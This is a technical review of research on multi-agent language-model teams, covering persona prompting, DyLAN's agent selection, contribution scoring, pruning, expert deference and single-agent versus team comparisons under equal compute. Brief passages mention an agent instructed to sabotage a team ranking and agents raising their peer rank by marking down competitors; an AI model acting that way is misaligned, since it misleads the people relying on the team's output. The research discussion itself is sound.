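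Real teams often break the condition that votes be independent. Agents in a standard debate give their first answers without seeing each other's, but when personas share a conversation, the second has read what the first wrote before it answers, so its vote is not independent.

For teams that pass work along and don't depend on blind first answers, separate agents and a single conversation performed similarly. The paper tested two sets of team designs with GPT-4o mini on six benchmarks of code, maths and reading. On average, the first set scored 78.9 with separate agents and 77.7 in one conversation, and the second set scored 79.0 and 79.4. The largest loss was on HotpotQA, where the first set fell from 72.1 to 68.4.

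The single conversation cut the estimated cost by 35% for the first set and 20% for the second. A model can store its intermediate calculations for text it has read, so a shared conversation avoids reprocessing that text for each agent. The estimates assume perfect reuse of the stored calculations.

Current reasoning models may also do some of this without assigned personas. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, compared the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 with that of DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base, on 8,262 problems. Shifts of perspective were 21 percentage points more common in R1's reasoning, after adjusting for its greater length. When the researchers trained small models by rewarding only correct answers and formatting, the models questioned themselves and shifted perspective more often as training progressed.

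Kim and colleagues interpret this as a simulated conversation among different characters. Their evidence depends on another model's labels for the text, and some of the labelled passages could equally be ordinary self-correction. In one chemistry problem, for example, R1's working included the objection "But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene." Under either interpretation, prompting a reasoning model for critics and second opinions may add less than it did for GPT-4 in 2023.

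### Professions in a debate

Giving each agent in a debate a different profession might make their answers more varied, but few studies test this directly. The survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) finds that designers usually assign roles by hand and rarely measure the effect of varying them.

Choi and colleagues, whose main tests favoured voting over debate, also tested teams of models with assigned professions on two benchmarks. They took the roles from DyLAN, which had selected them for similar subjects. The maths team had a mathematician, a lawyer, an economist, a programmer and a general assistant. The medicine team included a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician and a programmer. Each role was a short description, such as "You are a lawyer. You are good at law, politics, and history."

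The same model, Qwen2.5-7B, had answered the same benchmarks without professions. The comparison below gives accuracy in percent, and each debate had two rounds.

| Method | GSM8K, no roles | GSM8K, professions | Medicine, no roles | Medicine, professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, average | 87.1 | 80.5 | 78.7 | 78.9 |
| Vote | 94.0 | 93.7 | 79.4 | 82.4 |
| Fully connected debate | 88.7 | 80.3 | 80.5 | 84.2 |
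| Sparse debate | 90.3 | 89.0 | 80.5 | 83.5 |
| Central agent | 73.0 | 59.3 | 81.6 | 80.5 |

On medical questions, debate among the professions scored 84.19% and their vote scored 82.35%, a difference of five questions out of 272. On grade-school maths, the best debate scored 89.0% and the vote scored 93.7%, a difference of 14 problems out of 300.

On medicine, professions hardly raised the average agent's accuracy, but the vote got eight more questions right. Similarly, on maths, the average agent lost almost 7 points with a profession, but the vote lost only one problem. Professions may have made the answers more varied, so that the agents shared fewer mistakes, without making any agent more knowledgeable. However, these results come from one small model on two benchmarks, and the eight-question gain could be luck.

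Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, varied the personas in debates with 23 open models and found that the personas lowered accuracy. The personas used unusual styles of reasoning, such as a "Zen master communicating in koans". Each persona debate had the same number of agents and rounds as a debate without personas, so extra revision can't explain the difference.

To measure how distinct a team's personas were, the researchers converted each description into a vector using the model's own internal representation. They put the similarities between the vectors into a matrix S and calculated its determinant, D. For two personas with similarity s, D is 1 − s², so it is 0.19 when the similarity is 0.9 and 0.96 when the similarity is 0.2. For each model, they calculated D for every team of three from 50 personas and tested eleven teams, ranging from the most alike to the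 most distinct.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a debate without personas.

| Team | GSM8K | MMLU | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar personas | −4.3 | −4.2 | −7.3 |
| Most distinct personas | −2.7 | −1.3 | −4.4 |

Ferreira and colleagues call this loss a persona tax, because it appears even when the personas are nearly identical. The extra text in the prompt explains little of it, since the descriptions were only 11 to 19 words long and their length accounted for less than 9% of the variation between personas. They suggest that keeping up any assigned style uses capacity that a small model needs for the task, but they did not test this directly.

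More distinct personas recovered some of the loss, but they didn't make agents disagree more in the first round. This counts against the idea, which the medicine results seemed to support, that personas work by varying the answers. However, the medicine experiment used personas relevant to its questions, such as a doctor, while Ferreira and colleagues used personas such as a Zen master and did not test any matched to the task.

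Personas reduced accuracy less in more capable models. With the largest, Llama 4 Scout, the most distinct persona teams scored 87% on MMLU and 91% on CommonsenseQA, against 83% and 89% for votes over the same number of responses. Each test had only 100 questions, so this is weak evidence that large models might benefit.

### Expert personas and factual accuracy

Testing one persona at a time shows more clearly whether telling a model it is an expert makes it more accurate. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave nine open models 21,575 questions from 27 tasks covering facts, reasoning and maths. Some personas were experts in the subject, as in "You are an expert in biology". For each question, another model also wrote expert personas at three levels of detail, such as an expert in history, in ancient history or in Minoan civilization.

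Expert personas helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Llama-3.1-70B had the best results, improving on 37% of tasks when the experts had the middle level of detail. With the most specialised experts, Gemma-2-27B did worse on 22% of tasks and better on 11%.

The average effects were small. Each step up in specialisation added 0.8 percentage points of accuracy, and each step towards the task's own subject added 0.2. Subject-expert personas that stayed the same for a whole task gave no significant gain overall, but narrower ones written for each question did. The narrower personas also hint at the relevant topic. For example, a question about rounding might come with "an expert in properties of the ceiling function". The gain could come entirely from that hint rather than from the claim of expertise.

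Irrelevant persona details often lowered accuracy. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave the models names such as Gustavo or Yumi, or a favourite colour, and accuracy fell by almost 30 points in the worst case. They reported the worst of twelve names or six colours for each task, so the typical effect is smaller. But they also found a significant drop for names and colours in a regression across all the personas. Designers who give agents names and backstories to tell them apart may therefore be making the agents less accurate.

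Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that expert personas lowered accuracy on MMLU from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest description and 66.3% with a long one. They suspect that a persona pushes the model towards following style instructions at the expense of recalling facts. They also cite a study by Zheng and colleagues that found no reliable benefit from any of 162 roles.

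In one example, Mistral-7B had to find the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without a persona, it correctly reasoned that only one of the 36 outcomes gives less than 3 and answered 35/36. When given the persona of a maths expert, it wrongly counted nine such outcomes.

The two studies used different models and wording, so their results do not necessarily conflict. A long general persona may do harm even if a short one matched to the question does not. Neither study gives much reason to expect that the word "expert" helps a model use knowledge it would otherwise fail to use.

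Hu and colleagues compared expert personas matched to a task's field with personas from unrelated fields. For models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, every persona raised scores for reasoning, coding and science, and the matching expert did no better than an unrelated one, so the gain seems to come from having more text in the prompt. For Qwen2.5-7B, which did not have this training, the matching expert generally did better than an unrelated one, but most experts still lowered the model's overall score.

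Luz de Araujo and colleagues had models answer without a persona and then revise their answers as an expert. This lowered the smaller models' accuracy. In the two models with at least 70 billion parameters, it kept the benefit of expert personas and reduced the harm from names and colours. The test had no condition in which models revised their answers without a persona, so it doesn't show whether the persona improved the revision.

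### Advice and style

Personas have a clearer effect on how an answer is written. Hu and colleagues also used MT-Bench, where a language model grades open-ended answers out of ten. Long expert personas raised the scores for writing, role-play and extracting information from a text, the last by 0.65 points. They lowered the coding score by 0.65 points. In one writing example, the model drafted an email asking a supervisor for feedback. With the persona, it added a subject line and a numbered list of points for the supervisor to comment on, and the score rose from 7 to 9.

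A persona can also change which requests a model refuses. When Hu and colleagues told models to act as a safety monitor, the models refused 70.9% of harmful requests on one benchmark, up from 53.2%.

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, measured the trade-off on 1,140 open-ended questions. GPT-4o mini answered each with no role, a general expert role, or a specialist role chosen from a list of 38. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities. The table compares no role with the better of two methods for choosing the specialist.

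| Measure | No role | Chosen specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of expertise | 3.64 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.55 |
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Safety | 4.69 | 4.81 |
| Average of all six | 4.39 | 4.38 |

A gain in depth and a loss in clarity nearly cancel out in the average. Specialists did slightly better on requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain, averaging 4.40 against 4.38. They did worse on requests for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation, averaging 4.32 against 4.44.

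The specialists' answers were also substantially longer, with more caveats and technical terms. Language models acting as judges tend to score longer answers higher, so some of the apparent gain in depth may be due to length alone. More caution and structure may still help someone asking about chest pain, even if the answer contains no new medical knowledge.

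## Selecting the team by its members' contributions

Designers who choose personas by hand rarely check whether, say, a lawyer persona helps with a maths problem. DyLAN (Liu et al., 2023, revised 2024) adds such a check. It first runs a large group of candidates on a task, scores each one's contribution, and keeps the highest scorers for the real run. It also drops weak agents while the team is working.

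### A layer for each round

In DyLAN's layered graph, each agent sees only the latest answers, in shuffled order so that their position doesn't affect how it judges them.

On MMLU, the selected team has four agents and at most four rounds. Partway through, usually after the second round, a separate model call picks the best two of the four answers, and only the agents that wrote them continue. A full run therefore takes 4 + 4 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 13 calls.

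Most runs are much shorter, because DyLAN stops once two-thirds of the agents agree, which takes three agents in a team of four. DyLAN averaged 4.39 calls per question on MMLU, so most questions must have ended in the first round, before any agent had read another's answer. On those questions, DyLAN was a majority vote among four personas. Liu and colleagues did not compare DyLAN with a plain majority vote on MMLU, so it is unclear how much the rest of the system added.

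Stopping early also risks settling on a shared mistake. Suppose four agents are each right 60% of the time on a two-option question and err independently. At least three of them agree in the first round 65% of the time, and in 27% of those cases they agree on the wrong answer. Real models do worse because they tend to make the same mistakes. Agreement in later rounds is even weaker evidence. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) cites several studies in which a unanimous majority of peers consistently overrode a model's own answer.

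For code, DyLAN counts two programs as agreeing if their BLEU score, a measure of overlapping word sequences, reaches 0.9. Two correct programs often score lower, so early stopping saved only 11% of calls on code, compared with 66% on MMLU.

### The Agent Importance Score

To select the team, DyLAN runs all the candidates. Each agent rates the previous round's solutions from 1 to 5 in the same response as its own answer, so the ratings need no extra calls, and they need no answer key. DyLAN then divides the ratings each agent gives by their sum, so that they add up to 1.

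It then works backwards from the last round. The agents that gave the team's final answer share a contribution of 1 equally, and the others get 0. Each earlier contribution comes from the ratings that the next round's agents gave, weighted by those agents' own contributions:

I(t − 1, i) = Σⱼ I(t, j) × w(t − 1, i, j).

Here I(t, j) is agent j's contribution in round t, and w(t − 1, i, j) is the share of agent j's ratings that went to agent i's previous solution. An agent's importance score is the sum of its contributions over all rounds.

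Suppose three agents work for two rounds, and the first two agree on the final answer. The three agents' final contributions are then 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The first agent rated the first-round solutions 5, 3 and 1, which gives shares of about 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The second rated them 5, 4 and 1, which gives shares of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last round | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
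| From agent 1's ratings | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| From agent 2's ratings | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| First round, total | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Importance score | 1.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

If the team has room for only two agents, the procedure drops the third. The ratings it gave had no effect because its final contribution was 0. The procedure would drop it even if it had been right and the other two wrong. The score therefore measures agreement with the group and approval from those who agreed, so it reflects real contribution only where the group is usually right.

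The ratings may also distinguish poorly between agents. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that when models scored one another's outputs, the averages mostly fell between 0.90 and 1.0, with 1.0 near the highest that any model received. If both agents in the example had rated the solutions 5, 5 and 4, the totals would be 0.86, 0.86 and 0.29. Nearly all of the third agent's deficit would come from disagreeing in the last round.

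### Results with GPT-3.5

Liu and colleagues ran their main tests on a version of GPT-3.5 from March 2023, so the results are now mostly of historical interest. The table gives accuracy in percent and average calls per question. Each of the last two rows shows DyLAN with a different part removed.

| Method | MMLU | Calls | MATH | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 66.4 | 1 | 31.6 | 1 |
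| LLM-Blender | 67.3 | 6 | 31.7 | 6 |
| Debate | 69.3 | 12 | 32.4 | 8 |
| DyLAN | 70.5 | 4.39 | 35.7 | 7.15 |
| DyLAN, no agents dropped midway | 69.9 | 7.05 | 33.8 | 8.20 |
| DyLAN, no early stopping | 70.1 | 13 | 35.0 | 13 |

Early stopping mainly reduced the number of model calls. Dropping agents midway added 1.9 points on MATH and 0.6 on MMLU. The MATH result doesn't test selecting a team by contribution, because all four agents on that benchmark had the same prompt. In preliminary trials, prompting agents as experts in fields such as algebra and geometry had made no significant difference.

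Selection had more effect on the programming tasks in HumanEval. The full team of twelve candidates solved 76.2% of them, and the eight that DyLAN kept solved 82.9%, which is 11 more tasks. A single call solved 73.2%. But the team, unlike the single call, could run code. One reviewer was a syntax checker with no language model, another wrote and ran unit tests, and DyLAN used those tests to choose the final program. When GPT-4 picked eight candidates from their descriptions, it left out the syntax checker and the unit tester, and its team solved 78.0%.

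With GPT-4, a single call solved 88.4% of the programming problems and DyLAN solved 92.1%. Reflexion, an earlier method in which a single agent reflects on its failed attempts and tries again, had a reported score of 91.4% with fewer than half as many calls as DyLAN.

Selection had its largest effect in WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent must find and buy an item that fits a customer's request. Cutting eight candidates to four for each type of page raised the average reward from 53.0 to 68.3 out of 100. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents interfere with one another more in this kind of task. The test had only 50 tasks, and DyLAN succeeded at 42% of them, one more than BOLAA, another multi-agent system.

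*MASLab* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) later reran DyLAN and other methods on ten benchmarks with newer models. Scores are average accuracy in percent.

| Model | Single call | Self-consistency | Debate | DyLAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.9 | 61.6 | 62.4 | 62.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 62.1 | 63.8 | 63.6 | 61.5 |

DyLAN beat self-consistency by 0.4 points with Llama and lost to it by 2.3 with Qwen. On HumanEval it did worse than a single call with both models. With Qwen, it scored 79.9% and the single call scored 88.4%. MASLab lists DyLAN as a method without tools or an optimization step, so the rerun tests the layered discussion more than the selection of members and doesn't contradict the original result. Huang and colleagues also found that DyLAN moved from fifth to third on MATH when they scored every method by DyLAN's own answer-matching rule.

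### The 25-point gain in college mathematics

The DyLAN paper reports that selection raised accuracy on MMLU subjects by up to 25 points. The largest gain was in college mathematics, where the score rose from 40% to 65%. Liu and colleagues sampled a fifth of MMLU, which left 20 questions in this subject, so the number of right answers rose from 8 to 13.

They reported results for five subjects. The percentages correspond to these numbers of right answers:

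| Team | College maths | Management | Statistics | Clinical knowledge | Public relations | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 20 | 21 | 43 | 53 | 22 | 159 |
| All seven candidates | 8 | 16 | 28 | 37 | 12 | 101 |
| Four at random | 9 | 15 | 29 | 38 | 12 | 103 |
| Four picked by GPT-4 | 12 | 17 | 28 | 37 | 12 | 106 |
| Four by importance score | 13 | 19 | 32 | 40 | 13 | 117 |

The importance score did best in all five subjects, but in college mathematics it beat GPT-4's choice by only one question. Across all of MMLU, selection raised accuracy from 69.5% to 70.5%. That is roughly 28 more correct answers out of 2,800 questions, with 16 from these five subjects and only about a dozen from the other 52 combined.

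The team selected for college mathematics was an economist, a lawyer, a programmer and a mathematician. Liu and colleagues see such choices as evidence that a role's description poorly predicts how useful it will be. Some of the odd choices may be noise. The ten subjects in which the doctor ranked highest include clinical knowledge and anatomy, but also high school computer science and US history. Because expert personas add little knowledge, the seven candidates may have differed too little for any score to rank them reliably.

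The reported call counts mostly leave out the trial run. On MMLU, the seven candidates used 8.30 calls per question and the selected four used 4.39. Running the trial on every question would bring the total to 12.69, slightly more than debate. But a team can be reused, so a trial on a tenth of the questions would add less than one call per question to the average. When Liu and colleagues scored the candidates on a tenth of the data, the selected teams reached 72.2% on the five subjects, against 73.6% with all of it. DyLAN also chose its teams on the same questions it was tested on, a weakness in the main result that a smaller trial would reduce.

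### What a person still chooses

DyLAN can only choose from the candidates it receives. Liu and colleagues wrote some of theirs and took the rest from a public list of prompts, earlier papers and GPT-4. When nearly all the candidates suit some other task, they suggest copying the highest scorers instead of filling the team with weak ones.

A person also writes the rating prompt and decides how many agents to keep. On HumanEval, team size mattered as much as selection did. Four programmers and four reviewers solved 82.9% of the problems, while four programmers and two reviewers solved 77.4%. Three programmers and two reviewers solved 75.6%, slightly less than all twelve candidates did without selection.

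### Measuring contribution by leaving agents out

A more direct way to measure an agent's contribution is to run the team without it. Suppose agent A alone is right on 60% of questions, agent B alone on 50%, and the two together on 66%. Leaving out A lowers accuracy by 16 points, and leaving out B lowers it by 6. This method, called leave-one-out, undervalues agents that can replace each other. If A and B were identical, removing either one might not lower accuracy, so both would seem useless.

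The Shapley value, from game theory, averages the gain from adding an agent over every order in which the team could form. With an empty team scoring 0, A adds 60 points if it joins first and 16 if it joins second, for an average of 38. B adds 50 points or 6, for an average of 28. The two values add up to the team's score of 66.

Computing exact Shapley values requires an answer key and a test of every possible subset, or 127 teams for seven candidates and 4,095 for twelve. Liu and colleagues used a simplified version to check their importance score on teams of three. The importance scores were closer to the Shapley values than equal scores would have been in subjects that matched at least one agent's profession, but slightly further away in subjects that matched none. Both differences were tiny because the agents contributed almost equally.

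Later work looks for cheaper ways to do these tests:

- *Efficient Leave-one-out Approximation in LLM Multi-agent Debate Based on Introspection* (2025) estimates the effect of leaving out each debater with fewer queries than full reruns need.
- *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) replays a recorded run up to the removed agent's first turn, then has the remaining agents continue. An agent whose value comes out negative made the team worse.
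- *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) uses Shapley values when agents don't communicate and no model combines their answers. Otherwise, a language model reads the dialogue and estimates each agent's share.

A team's score can also change between reruns even if its members stay the same. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the rerun approach as both expensive and unstable for multi-agent systems built on language models.

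Rerunning a team with different subsets of its members can detect contributions that ratings of an agent's answers would miss. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), agents of different sizes propose plans and score each other's, and the system then picks one agent to do the task. Shapley values showed that the largest agent helped by scoring plans, even when a smaller and cheaper agent did the work. Selecting the team only by each agent's own answers might have removed the largest agent.

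### Better ratings

Other systems keep DyLAN's approach but change who rates whom. *DRF* (2025) bars agents from rating their own solutions and gives more weight to raters with a good reputation. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) points out that, even without self-rating, an agent can improve its rank by marking down its competitors. In that study, models' average peer scores tracked their accuracy on two benchmarks, but peer ratings of individual answers agreed only moderately with human ratings. This suggests that peer ratings are more useful for choosing a team over many questions than for dropping an agent partway through a single question.

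*UMAS* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) replaces ratings with the probability that the model assigned to each reply while generating it. When an agent revises its answer, UMAS gives the new confidence more weight if the agents whose replies it read were more confident than it was before the revision. The method estimates how likely the team's final answer is to be wrong, but doesn't remove any agents.

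In tests on DyLAN with GPT-4o mini over five benchmarks, UMAS gave a wrong answer a higher uncertainty than a right one 74.9% of the time. Random guessing would score 50%. The final answer's probability alone scored 61.7%, and the average over all replies scored 72.9%. Most of the gain therefore came from using the whole discussion, while weighing the peers added only 2 points. UMAS also rates longer replies as less certain, since every extra token lowers the probability of the whole text.

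### Pruned teams and random ones

DyLAN's ranker drops agents separately for each question, whereas *AgentDropout* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) learns in advance which agents to drop from each round. It gives every link between agents a starting weight of 0.5, samples many versions of the team, and runs them on a few dozen training questions. Links that appear in successful versions gain weight. It then removes the agents with the weakest links in each round, and then the weakest remaining links.

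With Llama 3 8B, AgentDropout averaged 68.7% over six benchmarks, compared with 65.7% for the full team and 64.2% for a single call. With the much larger DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 93.7%, 92.7% and 91.1%. AgentDropout used 21.6% fewer input tokens and 18.4% fewer output tokens than earlier methods. Unlike DyLAN's importance score, it needs training questions with known answers.

These comparisons don't show whether the method removed the right agents or whether removing any agents would have worked. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems* by comparing five pruning methods with random pruning of the same amount. They gave every method the same models, prompts and starting teams of six agents, and they fixed each agent's role. In some systems, removing the second agent moves the others up a list of roles,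 so the programming expert may become the inspector. A change in accuracy could then come from the new prompts.

The table shows the change from the unpruned team, averaged over four benchmarks and five topologies. Accuracy changes are in points, and the last column shows the learned method's change in input tokens per question.

| Method | Accuracy, learned pruning | Accuracy, random pruning | Input tokens |
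|---|---|---|---|
| AGP | −1.61 | −3.36 | −8,600 |
| AgentPrune | +0.70 | +0.52 | +1,900 |
| AgentDropout | +0.53 | +0.67 | −1,500 |
| DAGP | +1.29 | +0.08 | −1,700 |
| GPTSwarm | −4.74 | −0.11 | +100 |

On average, the learned methods lost 0.77 points and random pruning lost 0.44. But that comparison depends on GPTSwarm, which lost 86 points in one of its 20 tests after cutting a link that the whole chain of agents relied on. Without GPTSwarm, the learned methods gained 0.23 points and random pruning lost 0.52. AgentDropout did no better than random pruning. Repeated runs on MMLU varied by 0.6 to 2.1 points, so only a few of these differences are meaningful.

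AgentPrune removed links between agents but increased the number of input tokens, because it added a final agent that read everyone's output. *Adaptive Graph Pruning for Multi-Agent Communication* (2025) introduced AGP, which sets both the number of agents and their links for each task. AGP often removed almost the whole team, which lowered the score by 17 points in one test on HumanEval. Zhang and colleagues used only models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models might respond differently to pruning.

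One safeguard is to protect some agents from removal. The system in *Roles with Rails* (2026) ranks agents by contribution score, but it can't remove a protected checker or the last agent with a required skill solely because of a low score.

### Teams that do not defer to their best member

Removing weak agents would matter less if teams could recognise their best member and follow it. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested this with exercises from research on human groups. In one, a team of four agents ranked 15 items by usefulness after a shipwreck, and one agent, the expert, received the reasoning behind the official ranking. After four rounds of discussion, the team's error was 56% higher than the expert's own, and 59% higher when the others knew which agent was the expert. Human teams generally match their expert once they know who it is.

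The transcripts suggest that the agents compromised too readily. In a similar exercise set on the moon, the expert explained why a heating unit should not move up the list. Another agent called the expert's points valid but still proposed moving the unit up to eighth place. Errors were larger in teams that compromised more and in larger teams. But compromising also protected teams from sabotage, so an agent instructed to push a bad ranking did little damage.

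Pappu and colleagues also report that teams of different models fell up to 41.1% short of their best member on standard benchmarks, but they measured this against a perfect selector. Comparing the team with the best single model is fairer. The table gives accuracy in percent, with 100 questions per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Team | Team told whom to trust | Best single model | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
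| MMLU-Pro | 86.0 | 86.0 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 76.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 51.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28.0 | 36.0 | 29.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 73.5 | 79.0 |

The ordinary team was within 2 points of the best model on four benchmarks and 10.5 points behind on MATH-500. Telling the team which agent to trust on each question helped on four of the five benchmarks, so the agents didn't ignore expertise altogether. But that hint came from the answer key, which a real team wouldn't have.

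*Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (Chu, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agents do better when they remember which peers were useful. Six agents each received one passage, but only two of the passages helped answer the question. In each of three rounds, every agent chose one agent's answer to read and then revised its own. A learning rule guided these choices, using the correct answer as feedback. Some teams kept what the rule had learned from 40 earlier questions, while others started from scratch.

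With Qwen3-32B, agents in teams with memory chose a peer with a useful passage 4.9 percentage points more often than agents in teams that started afresh. Their final answers were no better, scoring 1.3 points lower on overlap with the correct answer (95% interval from 3.2 points lower to 0.6 higher). Teams that started afresh still scored 3.2 points above teams that chose peers at random, so learning whom to consult may have helped even though remembering it from earlier questions did not. The agents could read only each other's answers, which limits how much a well-chosen peer can help when a question requires combining two passages.

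## Teams against a single agent with the same compute

Self-consistency raises accuracy just by making more calls, so a team that beats a single call may do so because it uses more compute. Slashdot's *Anthropic Deploys Multiple Claude Agents for 'Research' Tool* quotes figures that Anthropic published in 2025, when its agents used about four times as many tokens as ordinary chats and its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many. The multi-agent systems therefore used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent.

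To make the comparison fair, a researcher has to decide what to hold equal, and every choice leaves something out. A limit on steps doesn't count how much an agent writes in each one. A limit on reasoning doesn't count the compute used to read other agents' messages, which only a team has to do. And under any limit, one side may use its full allowance while the other stops early.

### Five team designs on one thinking budget

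Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, limited the number of thinking tokens, which a model writes while reasoning, before it answers. The limit did not cover prompts or final answers, which favours teams because they exchange more of both. Tran and Kiela tested four models from three families: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. The questions came from FRAMES and from the part of MuSiQue that requires a chain of four facts. The models answered from memory, without a search tool.

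The single agent received the whole budget for one call. The teams divided the same budget among their workers:

- In the sequential team, a planner breaks the question into steps. Each worker does one step after reading the earlier results, and an aggregator states the answer.
- In the subtask team, a planner breaks the question into independent parts, which workers solve in parallel.
- In the roles team, two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic all read the full question.
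- In the debate, two agents answer, criticise each other's answers and improve on them, and a judge picks one.
- In the ensemble, several agents answer independently and a judge picks one, with no vote.

The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the four models and two benchmarks.

| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
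| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

With 500 tokens or more, the single agent has the best average. Its lead over the best team peaks at 3 points with 1,000 tokens and almost disappears at 10,000. The gap is widest for the DeepSeek model on MuSiQue. With 1,000 tokens, it scored 40.7% alone and 33.4% in its best team.

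The near-ties at large budgets overstate how well the teams did, because the single agent left most of its token budget unused. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, Qwen alone wrote an average of 1,307 thinking tokens on FRAMES and scored 26.3%. The ensemble wrote 5,571 tokens to reach the same score, and the roles team wrote 4,850 to reach 27.1%. Tran and Kiela did not test a single model that used its leftover tokens for more samples and a majority vote, which would have been a stronger baseline.

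The two approaches also solved partly different questions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, the single agent and the sequential team both answered the same 265 of the 1,175 MuSiQue questions correctly. The single agent alone got another 124 right, and the team alone another 72. Where only the team succeeded, its reasoning covered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent's. The team had usually drifted away from the question in the 124 cases where only the single agent succeeded, though in 23 of them the right answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer.

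### Gemini's thinking budgets

Debate's 8-point lead over the single agent at 100 tokens comes mainly from the two Gemini models. Debate led by 2.2 points on average with the open models and by 13.8 with the Gemini models.

Tran and Kiela could cut off the open models at exactly 100 tokens, but they could only request a budget from Gemini. Google describes this budget as a guide and sets a minimum and a maximum for each model. When they requested 100 tokens from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's interface reported 84 for the single agent and between 219 and 406 for the teams. This is probably because each call has a minimum, so dividing 100 tokens among several calls doesn't make each call shorter.

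On FRAMES, for example, the sequential team scored 65.4% at this setting and the single agent scored 36.8%, but the team reportedly used 281 tokens and the single agent 84. The extra tokens may not explain the whole gap, because when 500 tokens were requested, the single agent reportedly used 494 and still scored 60.0%.

However, the reported token counts are unreliable. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with a budget of 10,000 tokens, Google reported 1,687 thinking tokens for the single agent on MuSiQue, but the thinking text it returned was about 359 tokens long. Measured by visible text, the sequential team on FRAMES used more tokens than the single agent with a budget of 500 (599 against 373), rather than fewer.

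The same uncertainty affects the strongest exception to the overall result. On MuSiQue with Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate beat the single agent at all six budgets, by 3.0 to 10.4 points. At the 1,000-token budget, debate used fewer tokens than the single agent by Google's count (661 against 816) but produced about twice as much visible thinking, so an outside researcher can't tell which used more compute.

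Tran and Kiela also tried to make the single agent think longer by asking it to list ambiguities and compare interpretations before answering. With Flash on MuSiQue, this version beat debate at every budget, but with Pro, debate stayed ahead at five of the six budgets. The longer prompt did not consistently improve results with the open models.

They conclude that a single agent is the best system, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget above 100 tokens. The debate results with Gemini 2.5 Pro fit that conclusion poorly, and the reported confidence intervals look too narrow to be trusted to settle such cases. One interval for a score of about 41% extends only half a point either way, although sampling error on 1,175 questions would be nearly 3 points. The overall pattern is therefore more reliable than any single comparison.

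### The data-processing argument

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect the single agent to do better. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M the messages that a team's agents pass on. If the team produces M from C, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The formula is the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. It means that processing data cannot add information about something outside the data.

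Suppose a question has four equally likely answers, and the context contains two clues that together identify the right one. If an agent passes on only one clue, which rules out two answers, the next agent has to guess between the other two and can reach 50% accuracy at best, while an agent with both clues can reach 100%.

To prove this for error rates, let Pₑ(X) be the lowest error rate that any method could achieve by looking at X. Someone who has C can generate M from it, exactly as the team would, and then apply the best method for reading M. This gives an error rate of Pₑ(M), so Pₑ(C) ≤ Pₑ(M).

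The proof is correct, but it assumes ideal readers. A real model may fail to use a clue in a long context that it would use in a short summary. The proof also leaves out the thinking budget, so it doesn't establish why a fixed budget should favour one agent.

The inequality also applies to a model's own reasoning. Text that a model derives from a question adds no information about the answer beyond what the question and the model already contain. Yet the single agent's average rose from 29.0% to 41.8% when its budget grew from 100 to 1,000 tokens. Processing can help by making information easier to use, and so can messages between agents.

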